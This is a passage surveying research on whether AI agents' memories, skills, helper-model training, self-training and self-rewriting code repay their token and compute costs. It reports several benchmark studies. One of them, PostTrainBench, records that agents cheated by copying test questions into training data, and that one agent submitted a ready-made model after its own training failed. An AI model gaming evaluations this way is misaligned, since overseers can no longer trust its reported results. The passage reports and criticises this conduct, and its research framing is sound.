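For stored knowledge, the natural alternative is to spend the same tokens on the task. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, made that comparison on WebArena, a set of realistic test websites. They used 655 tasks on four sites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. Agents did each site's tasks in sequence and could carry knowledge forward. Three methods did so in different ways:

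- **Agent Workflow Memory (AWM)** writes general descriptions of how to do a kind of task and adds the closest one to the prompt.
- **Agent Skill Induction (ASI)** writes Python functions that carry out several clicks or entries at once.
- **ReasoningBank** stores short lessons from successes and failures.

Agents using these methods could take ten steps per task. The plain agent stored no memories but could take 15 steps, and a simple program removed duplicated text from the pages it read. Hajimiri and colleagues counted all the tokens, including those used to write, check and retrieve memories, and ran everything three times. The table shows the results with Gemini 3 Flash. The first two rows come from a separate test of the plain agent without the text removal, and are averages over the four sites, weighted by number of tasks.

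| Agent | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Of which for memories or skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 steps, full page text | 41.4% | 72,700 | 0 |
| Plain, 15 steps, full page text | 45.4% | 82,700 | 0 |
| Plain, 15 steps, duplicates removed | 44.8% | 73,600 | 0 |
| AWM, 10 steps | 39.3% | 99,300 | 6,000 |
| ASI, 10 steps | 41.0% | 107,300 | 19,200 |
| ReasoningBank, 10 steps | 39.3% | 82,600 | 21,200 |

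The plain agent also solved the most tasks with the other two models. With Qwen 3.6-27B, it solved 42%, compared with 37% to 40% for the three methods, and used fewer tokens than any of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, it solved 33%, compared with 25% to 29% for the three methods.

The results were closer on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software. Hajimiri and colleagues ran it only with Qwen. The plain agent and ReasoningBank both solved 55.6% of tasks, but the plain agent used 109,400 tokens per task and ReasoningBank used 120,300. AWM solved 53.5% with 102,800 tokens per task.

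The need for an equal-budget control is clearest in tasks on the shop's administration pages. With ten steps each, the agent with ASI's skills solved 52.7% of those tasks and the plain agent solved 48.7%, an apparent gain of four percentage points from the skills. But the agent with skills used 139,400 tokens per task, while the plain agent used 103,500. With 15 steps and full page text, the plain agent solved 57.1% using 119,800 tokens per task, so the extra tokens helped more when used for steps and page text than for skills.

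Across all four sites, the plain agent did about as well as ASI and slightly better than the other two, even with ten steps. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found larger benefits because they used weaker models, which needed more help.

### Why the memories cost more than they saved

AWM and ASI had no break-even number because their agents used more tokens with the memories or skills than without them. Even excluding the tokens used to make and manage the memories or skills, the agents used about 93,000 and 88,000 tokens per task, compared with 72,700 for the plain agent with the same number of steps. Retrieved instructions and descriptions of available functions go into the prompt at every step, so each step uses more tokens.

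Many of the memories were also poor. A language model used the agent's written output, and sometimes the final page, to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, and it was often wrong. On the shopping site with Gemini, about half of the attempts that led AWM to write a workflow had failed. On the forum, 11% had failed, and this was the only site where AWM matched the 15-step plain agent.

ASI tested its functions before saving them, but a function could fail and still pass its test if the agent recovered. One saved function for requesting a refund always submitted the reason that the product "broke after just three days of use". Better checking might therefore make memories more useful, but it would also use tokens.

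### Objections to the comparison

The budgets match only approximately. Hajimiri and colleagues controlled the number of steps rather than tokens, because agents' token use varies from task to task. With Gemini and Qwen, this usually favoured the memory methods, which used more tokens on average. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used 2% more tokens than AWM and 11% more than ReasoningBank, so part of its advantage could come from a larger budget.

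The text removal is a stronger objection to the token counts than to the success rates. Only the plain agent got shortened pages in the main comparison, but with full page text and 15 steps it solved slightly more tasks than ReasoningBank and used about as many tokens. Hajimiri and colleagues also gave all three memory methods the shortened pages on the shopping site. The closest result was ASI with Qwen, which solved 45.8% of the tasks, compared with 46.0% for the plain agent, but used 30% more tokens.

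Raising the step limits did not change the results much. On three sites with Qwen, Hajimiri and colleagues raised the limits to 15 steps for the memory methods and 20 for the plain agent. The plain agent solved 48.6% of tasks using 106,200 tokens per task, and ASI solved 47.4% using 145,600. Chance could explain the small difference in success rate, but not the difference in tokens.

Extra tokens don't always help a plain agent this much. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) had an agent attempt each task three times and take the majority answer, which used about three times as many tokens. Accuracy rose from 38% to 44% on questions that required combining several facts, but only from 62% to 63% on checking factual claims. An equal-budget control is a hard test for a memory method only if the plain agent can make good use of the extra tokens, as it did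 on WebArena, where some tasks needed more than ten steps.

The choice of tasks also limits the result. Most tasks in WebArena and WorkArena are self-contained, so an agent rarely needs to remember what happened in an earlier one. But the chess agents that Singh and colleagues studied played the same game every time and gained a great deal from saved programs. The averages also combine early tasks, when the memory is almost empty, with later ones, so we can't tell from them whether the memories had begun to help by the end.

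### Preparing before the request arrives

All three methods kept using tokens to add to their memories throughout the test. Hajimiri and colleagues note that their argument does not cover preparation before deployment, because the compute it takes can be spread over many later uses. ReasoningBank, for example, used 21,200 tokens per task to manage its memory. Without them, the agent would have used about 61,400 tokens per task, fewer than the plain agent with ten steps. If the same memory served ten times as many tasks, building it would take at most about 2,100 tokens per task. This is a rough estimate, because part of the 21,200 went on retrieval, which would continue. ReasoningBank also ran on different code with different prompts, which may explain some of the saving, and it solved slightly fewer tasks than the plain agent.

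Sleep-time compute applies the same idea to the time between requests. The agent reads material it expects to need and stores conclusions that should make later requests easier. Suppose a user often asks about a contract that takes 50,000 tokens to read. Overnight, the agent uses 120,000 tokens to study it and write a 5,000-token summary. Each question answered from the summary saves 45,000 tokens, so after three questions the agent has saved more tokens than it used overnight. It takes more questions if some need details that the summary leaves out.

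Preparation can be worthwhile even if it never saves tokens overall, because the user waits less for each answer and the work can run when computing power is cheaper. But the agent has to predict what people will ask, and if no one asks about the contract, all 120,000 tokens are wasted. For web agents, Hajimiri and colleagues add that preparation works badly when an agent seldom returns to a site or when the site changes before the agent can use what it learned.

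## Training a helper model or the agent's own weights

In the tests by Hajimiri and colleagues, memories used extra tokens partly because the agent had to reread them at every step. An agent can avoid this rereading by training what it has learned into a model's weights. But it first has to gather examples, run the training and test the result, and training can damage abilities the model already had.

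### From examples to changed weights

The agent first collects examples of good work from its own successful runs, a stronger model or public data. It then fine-tunes a model on them. Often it trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights, because this needs less memory than changing every weight. Next it compares the new model with the current one on held-out tasks. If the new model does the work better, or equally well for less money, the agent or its operator starts using it.

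An agent can train a helper model without changing its own weights, whereas training its own weights can affect everything it does afterwards. The agent can also train a separate successor, which counts as capability investment only if the successor takes over the agent's later work. Training a model for somebody else counts as work on a task.

### When a helper model repays its training

Suppose an agent has to label a large batch of customer records (the prices here are invented). It can have a large model label every record at $0.004 each. Or it can have the large model label 3,000 records for $12, train a helper model on those labels for $15, and have the helper label the remaining records at $0.0002 each.

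The job requires the first 3,000 labels either way, so the only extra cost is the $15 for training. The helper saves $0.0038 on each later record, so by the break-even formula it recovers the training cost after about 3,950 of them. The helper is therefore cheaper for any job of more than roughly 6,950 records. For 100,000 records, using the large model alone would cost $400, while training and using the helper would bring the total to $46.40.

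Mistakes and checks raise the threshold. Each row of the table adds to the one above, except the last, which replaces the 5-cent correction with a 20-cent one.

| Added cost | Saving per record | Helper is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.0038 | 6,950 records |
| Large model rechecks one label in ten | $0.0034 | 7,410 records |
| Helper gets 2% more labels wrong, at 5 cents per correction | $0.0024 | 9,250 records |
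| The same mistakes at 20 cents per correction | Less than zero | Never |

If a training run fails, a second $15 run would raise the threshold from about 6,950 records to 10,900, assuming no checks or mistakes.

Mistakes matter more when the helper has to complete a chain of steps. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) argues that a model that uses less energy per call may use more per completed task, because one failed step can ruin the task. If a large model gets each step right 99% of the time and a small one 95%, the large model would complete 82% of 20-step tasks and the small one 36%. Even if the small model used half as much energy per step, it would use about 14% more per completed task, assuming every attempt runs to the end.

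### A helper in customer service

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a replacement at Keeta, the international food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. GPT-5.4 had been running the customer-service agent, which answers customers and arranges refunds. To replace it with its own model of 31 billion weights, the company began by training that model on records of the existing system's conversations.

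After the new model had been trained to copy the old system, inspection still found failures in 6.42% of its conversations, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The company then gave the model five rounds of further training on its own failures. In each round, the model handled part of the live traffic while an outside frontier model looked for failures and identified whether the model, its instructions or a tool had caused them. Where the model was at fault, the outside model found the first wrong decision and prepared a correction. The model being trained served as both teacher and student. Only the teacher saw the diagnosis and correction, and the training moved the student's output towards the teacher's.

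After five rounds, the failure rate was 1.97%. Customer satisfaction started 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's and was 1.7 points above it in the latest period. Fully replacing GPT-5.4 lowered the serving cost per order by 70.5%. The failure rate is the measure closest to what the model trained on, so it may make the new model look better than it is. On simulated cases, which test whether a refund or cancellation actually happened, accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, still below GPT-5.4's. The satisfaction figures are better evidence that the replacement worked for customers.

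The 70.5% saving applies only to serving, so a break-even calculation would also have to include round-the-clock inspection, corrections, training and tests. Changes in business rules can also make the training obsolete. Jiang and colleagues try to limit this by mixing failures from several versions of the rules and judging each failure by the version in force at the time. The model should then learn to follow whichever rules its instructions contain.

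The company chose to train a replacement, and a person approves each release. The model learns from its own failures, but it never compares training with other uses of the money.

### Models that train themselves

In SEAL, an early example from 2025, the model chooses what training material to write but not whether to train, because the researchers built the training into the procedure.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), Lee, Xu and colleagues went further and had the updated model carry out the next round of improvement. Their method, MASS, alternates between two stages. In the first, the model looks for a good plan for dividing a research task among several copies of itself. It runs a plan, compares the result with its best so far, and revises. In the second stage, the model carries out the best plan for each task 18 times and ranks the results,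 and the researchers fine-tune it on records of the top 15. They leave the plan out of the training prompt so the model learns to organise its work without instructions.

Lee and colleagues ran two cycles with Qwen3.6-27B, training it on eight tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the trained model's results with the original's on three held-out tasks. The other rows of the table come from public benchmarks for scientific programming, machine-learning research, command-line work and software repair.

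| Measure | Original | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won against the original | n/a | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| ScienceAgentBench, tasks solved | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench, score out of 10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| MLR-Bench, papers delivered | 31 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks solved | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults repaired | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

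The gain on MLR-Bench came from finishing more papers, which is an improvement but doesn't show that the research got better. The average score of finished papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88, though the two averages cover different sets of tasks.

One control suggests that a general instruction to organise a team could have achieved much of the first cycle's effect. Across the eight training tasks and three held-out tasks, the model won 62.4% of comparisons with the original after one cycle. When Lee and colleagues gave both models this instruction, it won 53.5%. The original could already coordinate copies of itself but rarely did so without being told. An agent in that position might do better to save a paragraph of instructions before trying fine-tuning, which took about 19 hours on six H100 graphics processors, excluding the search for workflows and the runs that produced the examples.

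The training appeared to improve the model's ability to carry out further rounds. Its judgements of which result was better agreed with those of the outside models 73% of the time at first, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. When the original model carried out both its own workflows and the once-trained model's, the once-trained model's workflows won 64% of comparisons. This is direct evidence that one round of training can help with the next, although two cycles are too few to show whether the gains would continue. The researchers fixed the schedule in advance, so the model again could not choose whether to train.

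### Forgetting and the cost of testing

The small declines on the last two benchmarks in the table may be due to chance, but they are also consistent with forgetting, where training a model for one kind of work makes it worse at another. An agent that trains its own weights can therefore do worse on later tasks even if the training worked as intended.

*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a clearer loss in models trained to answer within a fixed number of tokens. One model was trained with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and later tested with a limit of about 64,000. It scored one percentage point higher than the original model on science questions but nine points lower on programming problems. In a related experiment with another model, making the trained version reason for longer did not restore the benefit that the model got from extra tokens before training.

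In a more extreme case, from customer service, Jiang and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of corrections, and training collapsed. They also tried another common method, which trains a model to prefer better answers to worse ones, but the model learned to hand customers over to a person immediately and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Both failed attempts, and the tests that revealed the failures, should count as effort spent on learning.

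Training a separate helper model limits the risk of losing other abilities. If the record-labelling helper forgets how to write poetry, the agent's other work is unaffected because it still uses the original model. After each update, an agent that changes its own weights has to test every ability it needs to keep.

### Agents that train other models to order

Several benchmarks measure whether agents can train models themselves. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents small base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. In each run, the agent had ten hours on one H100 GPU, with internet access, to raise one model's score on one benchmark. The suite combined four base models with seven benchmarks.

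The base models averaged 7.5% before training. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%, while the assistant versions made by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. Putting a few worked examples in the base models' prompts, with no training, gave 18.1%. Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 with the same time limit.

Agents did best on narrow jobs. One trained Gemma-3-4B to write calls to software functions with 89% accuracy, compared with 67% for Google's own assistant version of the model. Google's version had to serve many purposes, so the comparison is weak evidence of general training skill. But the result is encouraging for agents that train helpers, because a helper needs to do only one job.

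Agents had to train but could choose for how long, and most stopped well before ten hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours. Among agents with the same harness, longer runs tended to score higher, which suggests that some agents stopped too soon. But Claude Opus 4.5 gained little after about five hours.

Planning was also a problem. In one run, Opus 4.5 started training on 203,178 examples, which would have taken almost 15 hours. It lost nearly six hours before the training job timed out. With about four hours left, it switched to 20,000 examples and later to 30,000, eventually raising the model's score on a programming test from zero to 37%. A short trial would have shown that the original job would take too long.

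Some apparent improvements came from cheating. Agents copied test questions into the training data, and one submitted a ready-made assistant model after its own training failed. An automated judge flagged cheating 12 times in 84 runs by Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent. Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the base model's score. Otherwise, a model that had memorised the test would have appeared to be more capable after training.

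*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sets larger tasks on more powerful hardware. Three of its six tasks involve training: building a language model from scratch, preparing a base model for later reinforcement learning, and using reinforcement learning to produce a coding agent. For each, the agent has 12 hours on four GB300 GPUs and no internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code harness matched or beat the human-built reference on all six tasks. It scored 1.25 on the benchmark's overall index, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60.

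The references are established recipes and software running on the same hardware, so Opus 5.5 was not competing with people under the same time limit. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents in general can't train useful models.

Two of these tasks involve a version of the choice between improving and producing. An agent that trains a model from scratch can first spend time making its code faster, which lets it train a larger model in the remaining hours. In the preparation task, the agent has far more data than it can use and doesn't know which tests will determine its score. Trial runs help it choose the data but take time from the main run. In both tasks, though, the benchmark requires the agent to train a model.

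### Changing how models learn

A better training method can help every later model that uses it. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find one by giving them ten research projects. Eight came with training code, and two with code that combines or trims finished models. The agent had four hours on one B300 GPU to improve the code. The harness then ran the revised code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result on a measure the agent couldn't consult while it worked.

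A score of 0.1 means the agent's code did as well as the original, and 1.0 is a perfect result. The average over 290 attempts with six models was 0.166, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. The scale makes progress look small, because a perfect result can require 100% accuracy, which may be out of reach for any training method. The count of failures is a more useful warning. 124 of the 290 attempts scored below the original code, so an agent that adopted its changes without the long test would often have harmed the next model.

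Most agents adjusted settings such as the length of training. Of the 263 submissions that made a change Chi and colleagues could classify, 122 altered how the model learns, for example by changing what the training rewards. Those 122 submissions averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest, but stronger models made such changes more often, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the changes alone.

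For the GPT-5.6 models, moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the median cost per task from $1.69 to $34.60 and the average score from 0.094 to 0.204. At the lowest setting, the agents did slightly worse on average than if they had not changed the code.

A few agents worked on better measurement before they changed anything. One had to find the best way to average 72 versions of an image-recognition model, and testing a single mixture took about 190 seconds. At that rate, four hours would allow about 75 tests. The agent cut the time to 0.38 seconds by keeping the necessary data in GPU memory, which let it compare several methods thoroughly. However, even the best submission on that task raised accuracy only from 68.6% to 70.1%.

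### Whether an agent would choose to train

These studies show what agents can do once someone has decided to train a model, but not how well agents would make that decision themselves. A brief search found no test in which an agent can choose between training a model and doing the work directly.

In the closest tests, agents choose between existing resources. In *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026), a routing agent picks a small or a large model for each step and can call the large one only a limited number of times. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) offers cheap and expensive ways to gather evidence. On tasks that needed the expensive way, GPT-5.4 used it in only 3 of 115 cases, even when the budget was twice its cost. Gemini used it in 19% of tasks where cheap evidence was enough, once the budget was loose. Similar errors could lead an agent to train too rarely or too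 often, but neither test includes a lasting change that could help with later tasks.

The record-labelling job would be a simple test of that choice. An agent would receive the prices and between 1,000 and 100,000 records, and its score would depend on the total cost, including the cost of correcting wrong labels. An agent that understood when training a helper saves money would label small batches itself and train a helper for large ones.

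## Agents that rewrite their own code, and the cost of testing the changes

An agent can also improve by rewriting its own code, without training a model. Writing a change usually takes few tokens, but testing it can take more tokens than the agent's ordinary work, because each new version has to attempt a set of tasks.

### Proof instead of testing

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, uses proofs instead of tests to decide whether to change its code. According to his *Gödel Machines*, it can rewrite any part of that code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The proofs start from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber writes that the axioms describe the hardware, the original program, any knowledge of the environment, and a goal, such as maximizing the total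 reward the machine can expect in future. One part of the program searches through pairs of a proof and a new program until it finds a proof that switching to the new program would serve the goal better.

The alternative to switching is to go on searching, so the machine has to prove that

*U*(switch now) > *U*(keep searching),

where *U* is the expected value of the goal. A rewrite that beats the present code is not enough. If an even better one would probably turn up soon, the machine should wait for it, and if more searching would use up time worth more than the likely gain, it should switch. The stopping rules for reasoning programs weigh the same things, but they rely on estimates. Schmidhuber calls the resulting rewrites globally optimal. They may even remove the part that searches for proofs.

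The guarantee covers only improvements that the machine can prove from its axioms, and for agents built on language models, no improvements may be provable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new tool for running tests, which may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on how its model was trained. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms that predict how the model will respond to it, and nobody has such axioms. Their system therefore tests each change on a benchmark.

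### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of agents that share a language model but differ in their code. The archive starts with one simple agent that can run shell commands and edit files. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent at random, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. Every agent in the archive has some chance of selection.
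2. **Propose a change.** The parent examines records of its own benchmark runs and proposes a feature to add.
3. **Edit.** The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, it attempts another 140 if it has solved more than 40% and ranks among the top two in the archive.

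A new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Keeping lower-scoring agents is useful because good changes sometimes build on harmful ones. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. The system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) also alternates between benchmarking and editing itself, but it has no comparable way to explore several branches.

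After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DGM's success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, so at least some of the improvement carried over to another benchmark.

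Many of the edits were ordinary engineering, such as letting the agent view and replace parts of files instead of whole files, or having it make several attempts at a task and a model pick the best. Making several attempts uses more tokens on every later task, so part of the higher success rate probably comes from spending more effort on each task.

A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. If all 80 new agents passed the first stage, they would make at least 4,800 task attempts in total. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, put the cost of earlier searches on SWE-bench at $22,000 or more. If each additional repair is worth $10, a 30-percentage-point rise in the success rate is worth $3 per task. A $22,000 search would then pay for itself after about 7,300 tasks, provided the cost of running the agent stays the same.

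### Estimating the promise of a lineage

An agent with a high score doesn't always produce good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore judges an agent by its whole lineage, meaning the agent and everything descended from it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out its rule before extending it. Let *s* and *f* be the lineage's total successes and failures on benchmark tasks. For each agent, HGM draws a random number from the distribution

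Beta(*κ*(1 + *s*), *κ*(1 + *f*)),

and edits the agent with the highest draw. The draws centre on roughly the lineage's success rate and vary less as results accumulate, so a lineage with few results still gets an occasional chance. The constant *κ* controls how much they vary.

Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants have solved 20 of 80, while agent B has solved 9 of 20 and its descendants 48 of 80. Counting each agent together with its descendants, the success rate is 32% for A and 57% for B, so HGM will nearly always edit B, even though A's own score is higher.

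HGM also tests one task at a time, and it adds a new agent only when *N*^*α* is at least the number of agents in the archive, where *N* is the number of tests so far and *α* is a setting between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0.5, an archive of ten agents can grow after 100 tests, and one of 20 after 400. According to *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, knowing a lineage's true promise would be enough to imitate the original Gödel machine under certain assumptions. HGM can only estimate this promise, and Fu and colleagues object that the estimate is noisy because an agent that happens to get easy tasks looks better than it is.

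### Judging code before testing it

SIFT, the system that Fu and colleagues built in 2026, asks for a cheap opinion before the expensive test. A language model reads the code of two agents, without seeing any benchmark tasks or results, and picks the better one. Each new agent goes through up to ten such comparisons with the strongest agents so far. From the wins and losses, SIFT calculates a strength *θ* for each agent, using a model in which agent *i* beats agent *j* with probability

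*θ*ᵢ / (*θ*ᵢ + *θ*ⱼ).

It chooses parents by their rank in strength, their rank in benchmark accuracy, and how often it has already edited them. The search can continue while tests are running, and the most promising agents go to the front of the queue.

Fu and colleagues put the cost of writing one edit at about 12 cents, ten comparisons at 44 cents, and testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks at $6. Testing a change on those tasks therefore costs about 50 times as much as writing it.

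With OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks, SIFT reached 35.1% on Polyglot after 30 edits, compared with DGM's 30.7% after 80. The run cost $150 and took less than five hours, and three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. SIFT wrote and judged its edits with newer models than the one DGM used, which may explain part of the gain. At the listed prices, writing and judging 30 edits costs about $17, so most of the $150 probably still went on tests.

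A search that relies on a judge can go wrong if the judge's scores are unreliable. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system that also improves its judge. The judge stays the same during each phase of the search, and a new one can replace it only if it does better on examples with trusted answers. After a replacement, the system discards the old judge's scores.

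### Searching without benchmark tasks

ELITE, the method in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), uses no benchmark tasks in its search. In each round, the agent looks for weaknesses in its own code and proposes seven changes. It implements each one separately, starting from the same version. Simple scripts reject any result that doesn't run. The agent then reads the remaining versions, decides which changes are compatible, and writes them into a single new version. That version replaces the old one if it passes a slightly stricter set of scripts, which check that it can call tools and complete its main loop.

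The comparison of ELITE with DGM and HGM used the same starting agent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for everything. The table shows averages over three runs. During the search, only the DGM and HGM runs tested agents, and they used only 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

| Method | Task attempts during search | Cost of search | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | n/a | n/a | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
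| DGM | 810 | $45 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 800 | $30 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 0 | $8 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Pro scores overstate how well DGM and HGM work, because the same 60 tasks guided those searches. On the other two benchmarks, ELITE improved the agent and the other methods barely changed it. In a further run, Ren, Rong and colleagues tested the seven versions on 30 of the Pro tasks and kept the best one each round. The final agent solved 91.7% of Pro but only 62.0% of Polyglot. Repeated testing on a fixed set of tasks can therefore be expensive and still favour changes that help only on those tasks.

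Without the scripts, the average over the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, well below the starting agent's 62.7%. Checks that use few resources to catch broken code seem well worth running, whatever one concludes about benchmarks.

Without the benchmark, the agent also can't tell when to stop. In one run that Ren, Rong and colleagues examined afterwards, the first accepted update raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four together added only five points, and two of them lowered the score. An agent that could see these results might have stopped after the first update.

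DGM cost $45 here, compared with the $22,000 or more that Fu and colleagues gave for earlier searches. The two figures come from different benchmarks and models, but cheaper models and fewer tests clearly account for much of the drop in cost.

### The cost of improving on the job

All of these systems search for improvements before they start working on tasks. An agent that improves while it works has to use tokens on updates as the tasks arrive. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how many tokens such an agent uses for learning, which they call the "RSI tax".

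They used two task streams. The first has 105 software tasks in seven chains of 15, with one code repository per chain, and the agent loses what it has learned at the end of each chain. The second has 89 varied tasks in a computer terminal, and here the agent keeps what it has learned throughout. Only the first attempt at a task counts towards the score, and a method can learn from the task only afterwards. An agent that never changes served as the baseline for five methods:

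- **ReasoningBank** stores short lessons, as in the website tests.
- **EvoSkill** writes skills, tests them on recent tasks and keeps up to three versions of the agent.
- **Meta-Harness** rewrites the harness and adopts the new version only if it scores higher on recent tasks.
- **RRSI** also rewrites the harness, but a critic screens each change before testing.
- **Simple Reflection with Notes** keeps one note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model revises the note if any of them failed, and the harness includes it in later prompts. This method tests nothing.

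Each cell of the table gives the share of tasks solved and the total tokens in millions, including learning cost.

| Method | Software, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Software, GPT-6 Luna | Terminal, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Terminal, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 43.8%, 488 | 38.1%, 180 | 69.7%, 186 | 66.3%, 79 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.0%, 521 | 37.1%, 191 | 69.7%, 199 | 67.4%, 85 |
| EvoSkill | 41.0%, 1,167 | 40.0%, 612 | 71.9%, 899 | 68.5%, 359 |
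| Meta-Harness | 45.7%, 977 | 40.0%, 496 | 77.5%, 763 | 65.2%, 318 |
| RRSI | 44.8%, 1,093 | 39.0%, 574 | 74.2%, 606 | 61.8%, 454 |
| Revised note | 48.6%, 493 | 41.0%, 157 | 78.7%, 215 | 68.5%, 87 |

The revised note matched or beat EvoSkill, Meta-Harness and RRSI in every column. On average it used 71.0% fewer tokens than EvoSkill, 68.2% fewer than RRSI and 65.6% fewer than Meta-Harness. Compared with no learning, it raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points and total tokens by 3.6%. With GPT-6 Luna on the software tasks, it reduced total tokens by 12.6% because the agent used fewer tokens on the tasks themselves. The memories that Hajimiri and colleagues tested on websites had mostly increased token use.

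### Where the tokens went

Testing accounted for 74.8% of the learning cost for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI. For EvoSkill, writing the skills themselves accounted for only 0.2%. With DeepSeek on the 89 terminal tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had, compared with 182 million for the tasks themselves.

Some of this testing could not have changed anything. At one point in the terminal stream, the current Meta-Harness version had solved all the recent tasks, so no new version could score strictly higher, as required to replace it. The system still used about 600,000 tokens to test one. In another case, EvoSkill used 58 million tokens, about a third of what the agent used for all 89 tasks, on a round of retesting and extra attempts that produced no new skill.

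Many artifacts also went unused, as in the tool libraries of earlier systems. Versions that never handled a later task accounted for 53% of the learning cost for Meta-Harness, 64% for ReasoningBank, 38% for EvoSkill and 24% for RRSI. Some of that testing may still have been useful, because testing a version that the system rejects can prevent a bad update.

The tests were also too small for the agent to learn much from them. Each used two or four recent tasks, depending on the setting. Suppose the current agent solves 70% of tasks and a new version would solve 78%, a gain about as large as the best ones in the table. If each attempts four tasks and their results are independent, the new version scores higher only 44% of the time, and the old one scores higher 25% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each version would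 have to attempt about 470 tasks. An agent partway through an 89-task stream can't run that many, so it must either accept changes on weak evidence or limit itself to changes that take little effort and are unlikely to do harm, such as adding a short note.

### A break-even calculation for Meta-Harness

The terminal tasks with DeepSeek show how far an expensive update can be from repaying its cost. Leaving out learning, Meta-Harness used 184.13 million tokens on the 89 tasks and the note method used 214.37 million. The rewritten harness was therefore cheaper to run, by about 340,000 tokens per task. But Meta-Harness used 578.45 million tokens on learning, and the note method used 0.28 million. By the break-even formula, Meta-Harness would need

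(578.45 − 0.28) / 0.34 ≈ 1,700 tasks

to catch up, if it made no further updates. If it continued to update after every four tasks, it would never catch up. Its 22 opportunities to update cost an average of 26 million tokens each, while four tasks saved only 1.4 million compared with the note. This estimate uses the average over the whole stream, which includes tasks from before the harness had improved, so the final version might save more per task.

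Both methods helped mainly by solving more tasks than the agent did with no learning. Meta-Harness solved seven more than the unchanged agent and used 577 million more tokens in total, or about 82 million per additional task solved. The note method solved eight more and used 29 million more tokens, or about 3.6 million per additional task solved.

### How far the result reaches

The difference in tokens is much more certain than the difference in accuracy. Zhang, Li and Wang ran each method once in each setting, with a single order of tasks. The note's lead over Meta-Harness was one task out of 89 on the DeepSeek terminal stream and three out of 105 on the software stream, which could easily be chance. The methods that used more tokens therefore showed no clear benefit over the note, but these results are too weak to establish that the note makes a better agent.

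Some of the token use also came from adapting the methods to task streams. The original EvoSkill tests skills on a fixed set of tasks, so it doesn't need to retest old versions. The adapted version retests them whenever the recent tasks change, and this took 54% of the tokens it used for learning. Even without the retesting, EvoSkill would have used about twice as many tokens as the note method. The strict rule that led Meta-Harness to test a version it could not accept was also an adaptation.

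The streams were also short. In a chain of 15 software tasks, the first update comes after four tasks and can help with at most 11 more. Few methods that repeatedly run an agent on old tasks could make up for the tokens they use in that time. A company that improves a harness once and then uses it for a million tasks has far more tasks that can benefit, and it might complete 1,700 tasks in a few hours. Finally, the totals count tokens instead of money, so text that a provider has stored counts in full, even though the provider may charge less to read it again.

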